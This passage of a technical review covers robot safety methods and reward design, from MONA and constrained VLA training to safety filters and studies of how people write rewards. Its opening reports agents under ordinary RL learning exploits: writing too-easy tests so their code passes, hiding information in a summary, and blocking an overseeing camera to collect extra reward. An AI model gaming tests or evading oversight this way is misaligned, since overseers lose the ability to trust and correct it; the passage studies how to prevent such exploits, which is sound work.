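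where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $q(s_t,a_t)$ is the overseer's approval of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The approval does the job of a value function, but it comes from the overseer's foresight and not from the rewards that the system later collects. For the vacuum cleaner, emptying the bin earns nothing at the time, and an overseer would have no reason to approve it. The dust it could collect afterwards doesn't affect the training of that action. An overseer could still approve a trip to the charging station, even though it interrupts the cleaning.

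Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models and in a small simulated grid world, not on robots. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed those tests. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that were too easy. MONA trained the first step without using the result of the second, and the model didn't learn this exploit. In another experiment, a language model could hide information in a summary and use it in a later decision.

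Of the three settings, the grid world is closest to robotics. An agent pushes boxes into a hole, and a camera is supposed to stop it once the first box is in. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera with one box and push in others for extra reward, while the agent trained with MONA did the intended task. In all three settings, MONA prevented exploits that agents learned under ordinary RL, without requiring the overseer to detect them.

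MONA also misses good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Ordinary RL can discover a strange first move because it leads to success many steps later, while MONA reinforces such a move only if the overseer already approves of it. An agent trained with MONA therefore tends to get less of the written reward, and it may also do worse at the real task when the written reward is sound. MONA doesn't prevent exploits that succeed within a single step. Its protection also fails if the overseer bases approval on how well the action turned out, because later rewards then influence the training of earlier actions.

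## What experiments show about putting constraints on learned robot policies

A planner that solves an optimisation problem can include a constraint such as $d\ge 0$, and the solver discards plans that break it. Many newer robots run on neural networks that don't accept such constraints. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, for example, is a network that computes the robot's next action directly from camera images and a verbal instruction. It usually learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. It doesn't compare plans, and it has no way to report that no safe plan exists.

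A policy can learn caution from demonstrations, but only about the dangers they contain. Writing a safety rule into the instruction isn't reliable either. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, found that such rules can have little effect on a policy's actions. They suggest this happens when the training data don't include such rules.

A designer can train the policy under a limit on unsafe behaviour, so that the network itself becomes more cautious. Alternatively, the designer can leave the network as it is and put a safety filter between it and the motors.

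### Training under a limit

SafeVLA (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the robot's task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in which unsafe events add to the cost. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists the indoor hazards that SafeVLA covers: corners, blind spots, dangerous equipment, fragile objects and critical points.

After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on this cost. In its simplest form the update is

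$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(\bar C-D)\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of the batch, $D$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 1. A batch with an average cost of 6 raises $\lambda$ to 1.2, and the policy then takes a small step towards behaviour with more reward and less cost, at that price. If the next batch averages 1, $\lambda$ drops to 1.15.

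Safety-CHORES, the test set for SafeVLA, puts a simulated wheeled robot with an arm in household rooms. In the navigation tasks, the robot must reach a place without running into hazards, and in the fetching tasks it must also handle an object. Tayal and Nambi trained SafeVLA and an unconstrained policy from the same starting network and ran each for 200 episodes. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations.

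SafeVLA cut the average safety cost of navigation from 13.2 to 1.82 and raised the success rate from 45 to 59 per cent. On fetching, the safety cost fell from 14.1 to 8.98, and the success rate rose from 15 to 34 per cent. Safety and success rose together partly because success was defined to include safety.

As with any CMDP limit, the average doesn't show how harm is distributed across episodes. An average cost of 1.82 per episode could come from a minor violation in nearly every episode, or from a cost of 18.2 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest.

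### Learning from imagined collisions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns that an action is unsafe by trying it. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a training method in which collisions happen only inside a learned world model. The model is a video generator that predicts the camera frames that would follow eight control steps of a robot arm. One network scores the predicted frames for progress on the task. Another uses the world model's internal state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step.

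The cost of an imagined run is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the researchers set the limit on the average cost at 0.2. A run with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, so every run could include a brief collision without breaking the limit.

The multiplier had little time to adjust. Training took only 20 to 100 updates, with $\alpha$ at 0.05. If the average cost had stayed at 0.3, 20 updates would have raised the multiplier by just 0.1. Its starting value therefore acted much like a fixed penalty weight, with the usual problem of choosing one. On one task, the *SafeDojo* researchers got these results:

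| Starting multiplier | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

The researchers chose a limit of 0.2. The task is also one of the 16 in their main comparison, which may slightly favour their method there. The policy they kept had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit. The update was therefore lowering the multiplier at that point, so any caution it still enforced came from a shrinking penalty. The researchers point out that a low predicted cost doesn't show that the policy meets the original limit in use.

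### Training that depends on whether a safe action exists

A penalty on cost applies everywhere, including in places where the robot is in no danger, and it can make the robot timid. Tayal and Nambi tried to avoid this with a network called a safety critic. For an image $o$ and an action $a$, the critic estimates $Q(o,a)$, the worst safety margin the robot will encounter if it takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It is a learned version of the reachability function that gave the cart its safe set. Training moves $Q(o,a)$ towards the target

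$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(o)+\gamma\,\min\{\ell(o),\,Q(o',a')\},$$

where $\ell(o)$ is the present margin, negative during a violation, and $o'$ and $a'$ are the next image and action.

In states where the critic's value $Q$ is above a small threshold, the policy learns only from the task reward. Where $Q$ is below the threshold, the policy learns only to raise $Q$. The cart would therefore train only for speed while it can still stop before the wall, and only for braking once it can't.

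The discount factor makes the critic give slightly too little weight to distant collisions. Suppose a robot on a long icy ramp can't avoid a collision at the bottom, and its margin is 1 until the collision and −1 afterwards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the critic's estimate $k$ steps before the collision is $1-2\times0.99^k$. This is positive when $k$ is 69 or more, so the critic would classify the robot as safe at that distance. The problem is much smaller for a machine like the cart, which can always stop within 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

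Tayal and Nambi compared their method with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, again counting a success only if the robot violated nothing.

| Task | SafeVLA: success, cost | ShieldVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a car among obstacles | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Driving a small wheeled robot indoors | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
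| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better in all five environments. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 per cent, but the reductions in the individual environments average 47 per cent. In three of the five, the robot still failed or broke a rule in at least half of its runs.

A further test on the small wheeled robot separated the effect of the critic from that of the switch between reward and safety. When the researchers used the critic as an ordinary penalty, without the switch, the cost was 7.80 and the success rate was 33 per cent. With the switch, the cost was 6.90 and the success rate was 54 per cent. SafeVLA's cost was 14.6, so most of the reduction came without the switch, which mainly helped the robot finish its task.

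The critic and the switch operate only during training. The finished robot runs the policy alone, and nothing checks its actions. When the researchers changed the colours and lighting of the indoor scene, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. They attribute ShieldVLA's lower cost to the switch taking effect earlier in unfamiliar scenes, which is puzzling because the switch doesn't run after training. The policy may instead have learned to keep a wider distance.

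### Safety scores from images

A safety critic needs a margin for every image, but labelling thousands of frames by hand is impractical. Tayal and Nambi instead used a vision-language model (VLM), a network that answers questions about images. For the driving tasks, the VLM rated each frame on how near the closest obstacle was, whether the robot was heading for it, whether they were touching, how much of the obstacle was hidden, and how much room was left to manoeuvre. The researchers took a weighted sum of the ratings as a danger score and converted it into a margin with a simple statistical fit. The fit needed only one label per episode, indicating whether anything unsafe had happened.

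Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven VLMs 250 images in which a robot had broken a stated rule and 250 in which it hadn't. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 per cent of the violations. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Tayal and Nambi used, called all 500 images safe. Tayal and Nambi used it differently, asking for graded ratings on narrow questions and correcting the scale afterwards, but the result is still a reason to test VLM ratings on each new robot.

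Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, asked whether image scores give advance warning of a collision. They trained driving policies in simulators where the cost appears only at the moment of contact. CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, compared the scenes with descriptions of safe and dangerous situations. A match with the safe descriptions earned a small bonus reward, while a match with the dangerous ones was supposed to raise the multiplier. The driving policy did not receive the images.

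The share of episodes that exceeded four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in the hardest of three traffic settings, but rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest. Tetteh and Fleming detected no change in the middle setting or in another simulator.

An experiment in a racing simulator tested whether four danger scores could anticipate contact. It used only steps at which the car was touching nothing, and checked whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Each result was the percentage of comparisons in which a step followed by contact within that window had a higher score than a step that was not. Chance would give 50 per cent, and a score that gave warning would be well above that. Across two policies, with and without an adjustment for differences between episodes, all 96 results were below 50 per cent, ranging from 14.9 to 49.7. The number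 of steps since the start of the episode predicted contact better, at 51 to 61 per cent.

A low result isn't always evidence against a warning. The match with the safe descriptions should fall before a crash, and a designer could perhaps use that fall. But the match with the dangerous descriptions also fell, when it should have risen. Its correlation with cost was almost the same whether Tetteh and Fleming looked 10 steps back or 20 steps ahead, so it carried hardly any information about timing.

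The multiplier can't explain the improvement in heavy traffic. The image term in its update was never larger than 0.005, while the gap between cost and limit was typically about 15. The update also used an average over the episodes in each block of 20,000 steps, which would have removed the timing of even a perfect warning. The bonus reward may have helped, and so may inactivity. Of the episodes with image scores, 28.6 per cent had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent of those without. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test for anticipation in the traffic simulator, so image scores may have given some warning there.

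A robot can easily satisfy a limit on collisions by staying still. In the racing simulator, no car finished even one stage of the route, and each method's average cost rose almost in proportion to how far its cars had moved. A low cost is therefore not very informative unless the robot also completes its task.

### Filtering actions at run time

A filter that uses a barrier condition needs distances, but a VLA policy works with images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that converts images into distances.

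1. A VLM reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the object into a cloud of points in space. The program drops the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre, as likely errors, and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid stands for the gripper.
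5. At each control step, a quadratic program finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

The last step solves

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge-10\,h,$$

where $h$ is the distance between the two ellipsoids. With 2 centimetres left, the gap may close at up to 20 centimetres a second, and with 1 centimetre left at up to 10. The calculation took about a third of a millisecond. The model behind it assumes that the gripper takes on the commanded velocity at once, so there is no braking distance to allow for. That is probably reasonable for a slow arm but not for a heavy or fast one.

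Hu and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that they made by adding obstacles to an existing benchmark. The policy was π0.5, a widely used VLA model. The filter raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent, and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent. Without the filter, the robot often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object it was supposed to pick up. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent with the filter.

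Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The robot still collided with something in almost a third of episodes, which they attribute mainly to perception errors. Sometimes the VLM picked the wrong object, the detector misplaced an object, or dropping points made an object look smaller than it was. The condition also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

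A correct intervention can also make the policy fail. For example, the filter might lift the gripper over an obstacle to a height that is rare in the policy's training data, and the policy may then behave erratically and never return to its task. Hu and colleagues suggest adding such situations to the training data.

### Filters that take the rule as text

AEGIS enforces one kind of rule, keeping the gripper away from an obstacle. Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter that receives the rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Like ShieldVLA, it relies on a critic that estimates the worst future margin, but this critic also takes the rule as input and keeps running on the robot. An action passes if the critic's estimate for it is above a threshold. Otherwise the filter tries alternatives, some from a policy trained only for safety and some from small random changes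 to the original action. It picks the passing alternative closest to the original.

The results in simulation were mixed. With camera images as input, the filter reduced collisions in a pick-and-place task from 76 to 46 per cent of episodes, but success fell from 100 to 40 per cent. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 per cent, while the share of dirt the robot removed fell from 62 to 6 per cent. The filter did best at stacking three blocks in a prescribed order. The underlying controller always reached for the wrong block first, but with the filter the robot picked up the right blocks in order in 80 per cent of episodes.

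Perception accounts for part of the general filter's weakness. When the researchers gave it the exact positions of all objects, the collision rate in the wiping task fell to 48 per cent. Separate filters, each trained for a single rule, had a rate of 18 per cent, so the general filter had also learned this task less well than they had.

The researchers tested transfer in scenes with two objects, where the rule named only one. In one run the controller moved the arm towards the named object, and in another towards the object the robot was free to touch. A filter that applies the rule correctly should block the first movement and allow the second.

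| Task | Objects | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Seen in training | 26% | 74% |
| Pick and place | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Seen in training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

With new objects in the pick-and-place task, the filter could barely distinguish what was forbidden from what was permitted, and the difference between the two fell from 48 percentage points to 8. Transfer was better in block stacking. With three blocks, the robot still followed the order in 82 per cent of episodes after the researchers changed two of the colours. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64 to 44 per cent. Every new rule was also of a kind the filter already handled, such as avoiding an object or picking up a block. Tabbara and colleagues say that the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys any rule.

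### Rules that depend on what happened before

A critic that judges the current image can't easily represent rules that have exceptions or apply only until somebody gives permission. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) presents the Legislated Planner, which checks such rules while it plans, rather than acting as a filter on a VLA policy. The planner grows a tree of possible action sequences, using a learned world model to predict where each action would lead. Small networks extract the relevant facts from each prediction, and a logic program for obligations, permissions and exceptions determines whether the result would be legal. The planner removes actions with illegal results and returns the best remaining branch, but it can miss a better legal route if the tree doesn't include it.

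Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) reports experiments in which a simulated arm pushed a cube across a nine-cell grid. The centre cell was off limits until the robot had taken the cube to a checkpoint, which turned a sign green if the robot had obeyed the law on the way. Over 400 trials, the law-abidance rate was 64.7 per cent, about 5.9 times that of the same planner without laws. The robot used the centre cell at 7.4 per cent of opportunities when this was illegal and 53.5 per cent when it was legal, so it was responding to the rule and not just avoiding the cell.

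The researchers also introduced a new rule in the middle of a run, requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. When the rule took effect, the cube was in the centre cell in 152 trials, including 112 in which the robot had been allowed to put it there. In 114 of the 152 trials, the robot had moved the cube to a legal cell by the next time step. Retraining a policy for a new rule would take far longer. But the planner needed about 12.5 seconds for every action, of which the legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds.

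Cognizant AI Lab identifies two sources of failure. The first is wrong perception or prediction. If the world model predicts that the cube will stop short of the centre but it slides in, the verdict follows correctly from a false prediction. The second is translating a legal judgment into a physical limit. A law may forbid entering a cell, for example, without settling whether a cube that overlaps the edge by a millimetre has entered it. The planner needs an exact boundary, and the one the designer chooses may not match what the law means. The system records the facts and the rule behind each verdict, so an engineer can at least find out which step went wrong.

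### Trained limits and filters on the same robot

*SafeDojo* tests SafeVLA, the AEGIS filter and its own method on the same VLA policy. The simulated results below are averages over 16 SafeLIBERO tasks, and the real-arm results cover five tasks with ten trials each.

| Method | Simulation: no collision | Simulation: task completed | Simulation: completed, no collision | Real arm: task completed | Real arm: completed, no collision |
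|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 40% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 76% | 70% |

The filter prevented the most collisions in simulation, but it also stopped the robot from completing many of its tasks. On one of the longest tasks, the filtered robot had no collisions but never completed the task. Tayal and Nambi found a similar pattern with a different barrier-based method, which had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five of their environments but a lower success rate in four.

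This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who found that their filter raised task success. The difference may come from the policies to which the filters were applied. Hu and colleagues' policy hit something in more than four fifths of its episodes, so preventing collisions also prevented many task failures. The policy in the SafeDojo comparison had already learned from collision-free demonstrations and had a collision in only about a third of episodes. A filter has fewer collisions to prevent there, and its corrections can still push the arm into positions unlike those in the policy's training data. Neither team tested this explanation. Each team's own method also performed better than the alternatives in its own experiments, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either.

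SafeDojo's lead also depended on the setting. When the researchers moved the obstacles to places not covered in training, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 49.6 per cent and SafeVLA's was 49.5 per cent. SafeDojo's lead on the real arm was large, but it was measured over only 50 trials per method.

Trials alone can't easily show that collisions are rare. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a collision, and the result covers only conditions like those of the test. A limit on average cost doesn't help, because it permits some collisions and doesn't determine which runs they happen in.

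A filter with a proof guarantees that the gripper and the obstacle won't touch on any run if the ellipsoids enclose them. In practice the ellipsoids often failed to do so, but engineers can measure how often this happens and improve the part responsible, for instance by enlarging the ellipsoids. Neither a trained policy nor a filter that relies on a learned critic has such a condition to check.

The two approaches could also work together. A policy trained under a limit would propose fewer dangerous actions, so a filter would correct it less often and push the robot into unfamiliar positions less often. The SafeDojo researchers recommend monitoring during operation alongside their training method, but they ran the filter only on the original policy, so their experiments don't show how well the combination works.

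## What studies of people show about writing objectives

The training methods and filters in the previous section leave the task reward as its designer wrote it. Proofs show that an incomplete reward can lead to serious harm, but they do not measure how often people write bad rewards. Researchers have studied this by watching designers at work and checking the rewards they publish.

### Trial and error

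Most designers write a reward, train a policy on it, watch the result and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

The researchers then watched 30 people write objectives. The participants came from four US universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Most were PhD students. Each had an hour to train a simulated agent and received $40, plus a possible $10 bonus.

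The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward per step for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

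The obvious reward is 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each participant's reward, so that poor training couldn't explain a failure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 ranked some wrong behaviour at least as high as the right one.

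One participant chose rewards of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and never eats earns a little under 0.5 a step. By a rough calculation, an agent that goes back and forth between water and food earns about 0.6 a step when the two are 3 steps apart. When they are 9 steps apart, it earns only about 0.4, because it spends most of its time walking and often gets thirsty on the way, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

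A reward of 0.5 for "hungry but not thirsty" is sensible as a grade for a single moment, but the algorithm adds it up over 200 steps. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants chose rewards by judging how good each state was, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. They regard this as the main cause of the invalid rewards.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also be valid but work well only with the algorithm its designer used, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, the agent had about 28 hunger-free steps per episode under a reward that one participant dropped, and 0.2 under the reward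 that participant submitted.

For the 68 per cent figure, "clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 training episodes, an average of only 4 steps out of 200 per episode. The test also replaced each participant's own algorithm with standard versions, so it shows that many people passed over a reward that worked better with those versions. It does not show that their final choice was the best one for their own set-up.

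A larger computer experiment supports the general point. Booth and colleagues trained the same algorithm on 5,196 different rewards and varied the horizon by changing only the discount factor. They ranked the rewards by how many hunger-free steps the agent achieved during training. The correlation between the rankings at 0.99 and at 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward gave about 94,000 hunger-free steps at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. The measure partly reflects how fast the algorithm learns, so different results don't necessarily mean different best policies. Still, a designer who tunes a reward at one horizon and then changes the horizon has to test the reward again.

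These results all come from one toy task, and the participants were mostly students who worked on it for an hour. Professional teams have more time and colleagues who check their work, but their rewards also have many more than four numbers. The 53 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often robotics companies get their objectives wrong.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 19 peer-reviewed papers that used RL for driving. They examined ten in detail, often after writing to the researchers for missing information, and developed eight checks that designers can apply to any reward.

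| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | A worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward makes too high a crash rate worthwhile | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Trained policies collect reward in unwanted ways | One mild case |
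| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that matters | All 10 rewards |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve training | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues treat the last three checks as warnings and the others as evidence of a fault. Some results involve judgement, especially the one for missing attributes, because there is no agreed list of everything that matters in driving.

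Shaping means adding rewards that steer learning towards behaviour the designer expects to be good. For example, one paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

A safe form of shaping has existed since the 1990s. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

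to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. If the score is zero wherever a drive ends, the additions cancel over the whole drive, except for a term that depends only on the starting point. They therefore can't change which policy is best. They also close a common loophole in which an agent goes round in circles to collect a reward for progress, because moving away from the goal costs as much as moving towards it earns. Knox and colleagues examined eight shaped rewards in detail, and none came with a guarantee of this kind.

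The preference check compares two simple cases. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher total. In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress earns 1 point, while a crash that throws the car out of its lane costs about 2. A 1-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway therefore scores about 501, and staying parked scores 0. (One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where ordinary road safety doesn't apply.)

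### The crash rate a reward implies

Under the other two rewards, the parked car scores higher than the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked what risk of collision would make driving score the same as staying parked. One of these rewards comes from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers 20 metres, and that a car that never moves stays parked until the 20-second time limit.

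- Successful crossing: 20 steps and the goal, $-0.2+1=0.8$.
- Crash halfway: 10 steps and a collision, $-0.1-10=-10.1$.
- Standing still: 100 steps, $-1$.

If the car crosses successfully with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving and standing still have equal scores when

$$-1=0.8\,p-10.1\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p=9.1/10.9\approx0.835$. That is about 5 successful crossings for every crash, or one crash every 0.11 kilometres. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one crossing in seven scores better than a car that refuses to go.

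The stricter of the two rewards comes from a paper on driving through crowds. It breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

The result depends on the time limit as well as the collision penalty. The intersection paper used a 60-second limit when the car's view was blocked. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, a car that stands still now loses 3 points, and the break-even point falls to about one crash every 50 metres. The collision penalty is unchanged, but the longer episode increases the penalty for waiting, which makes a riskier crossing worthwhile.

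The same arithmetic shows how large the penalty would need to be. With a 20-second limit and a collision penalty of $C$, the break-even number of successful crossings per crash is

$$N=\frac{C-0.9}{1.8}.$$

Matching the estimate for drunk teenagers, roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash, takes 100,000 crossings and a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

A penalty that size could stop an algorithm from learning to drive, because every attempt early in training ends badly and the algorithm may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value during training. A CMDP would avoid part of the problem, because the designer could state the tolerated crash rate directly.

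These implied crash rates are properties of the rewards alone, so estimating accidents on public roads requires separate evidence. In every reward that Knox and colleagues calculated, a safe trip scores higher than a crash, so a policy that can drive safely still scores higher by doing so. The implied crash rate matters when the available choices are risky driving and not driving.

Finding better numbers is difficult partly because the terms have different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all of them in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a trip worth $10 to a passenger justifies a risk of death of at most about 1 in 1.2 million, if nothing else matters.

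The terms of an objective can themselves be wrong. A reward proportional to progress gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

The preference check can be extended to more than two drives. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. With three outcomes, such as a safe trip, a parked car and a crash, there are three pairs to compare, and the CARLA reward ranks one of them wrongly. According to the paper, the measure can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them.

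### One reward for each environment

Designers often struggle to write a single reward that works in every environment, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one may break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and had a program combine the rewards.

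The program builds on inverse reward design and treats each written reward as evidence about what the person wants. If $\tilde\theta_i$ are the weights written for environment $M_i$, the probability that the true weights are $\theta$ is

$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_N)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,M_i).$$

Each factor works as it does in inverse reward design, so weights written for a kitchen with a vase but no people are evidence only about vases. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

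Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to write rewards for five grid maps, and 60 to write them for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods and set the weights with sliders. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. Regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan, was 69.8 per cent lower in new environments.

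Part of that improvement could have come from the statistical inference rather than from writing separate rewards. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of inference to the single rewards. This reduced the regret of the single rewards, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

In further grid-map tests, each with 80 people, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types per map, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

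The main limitation is that Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take. The studies therefore tested how well people can turn a known goal into numbers, not whether they would notice that a goal was missing something, which is the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes. The program also can't add a feature that has no slider.

### Correcting a robot by pushing it

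People can correct a robot's objective by pushing its arm, without writing any numbers. Robot arms usually treat a push as a disturbance, so they give way and then return to their planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as information about the objective. Someone who pushes the arm down while it carries a cup probably wants it to carry the cup lower for the rest of the task.

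The robot first works out what the whole path would look like if it followed the push. It then compares the features of that path with those of its own plan. In simplified form, the weights of its cost function change by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\big[\Phi(\text{pushed path})-\Phi(\text{planned path})\big],$$

where $\Phi$ lists the features and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Suppose the features are average height above the table and closeness to a laptop. With $\alpha=1$, a push that lowers the path from 0.6 to 0.4 metres raises the cost of height by 0.2. The robot replans with the new weights, so one push can change the rest of the motion.

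Bajcsy and colleagues found in a user study that robots that learned in this way did their tasks better and required less human effort. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reports a longer, similar investigation. In every task, participants used less effort and spent less time pushing when the arm learned than when it gave way and then returned to its old path. Each motion lasted 15 seconds. As in Ratner and colleagues' studies, the researchers chose the true objective and showed participants the desired path beforehand.

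A push can also teach the robot something the person didn't mean. If the push that lowers the cup also raises the path's closeness to the laptop by 0.05, the rule reduces the penalty for being near the laptop by the same amount. The robot may then pass closer to the laptop than anybody wanted. The problem is worse when the person is correcting something the robot has no feature for, such as noise, because the robot then attributes the push to the features it does have.

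In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot estimate how relevant a person's push is to the features in its model. If the push is a poor way to change any of those features, the person probably meant to change something else, so the robot learns less from it. This reduced unintended learning in an in-person study with a robot arm. The robot still doesn't identify what the person wanted, so somebody has to add the missing feature.

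### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in writing rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote several candidate rewards as code, and a program trained a policy on each. GPT-4 then used the training results to write improved candidates. The final rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

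The program measured success with a task score that people had already written, such as how fast a robot ran. This is reasonable when a good score exists, but good scores are hard to write for driving or household work. Beating an expert's reward is also a weaker test than the one Booth and colleagues used, because the expert's reward may be wrong too, and a high score in the training environment doesn't show that the best policy is right in other layouts.

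Later systems change how the search works or who judges the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) and *ROOT* (2026) both cite RF-Agent, which searches through a branching tree of candidate rewards, and REvolve, which improves rewards with human feedback. A person who watches the robot can object to behaviour that no written score would penalise. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs will probably not appear in the clips people watch.

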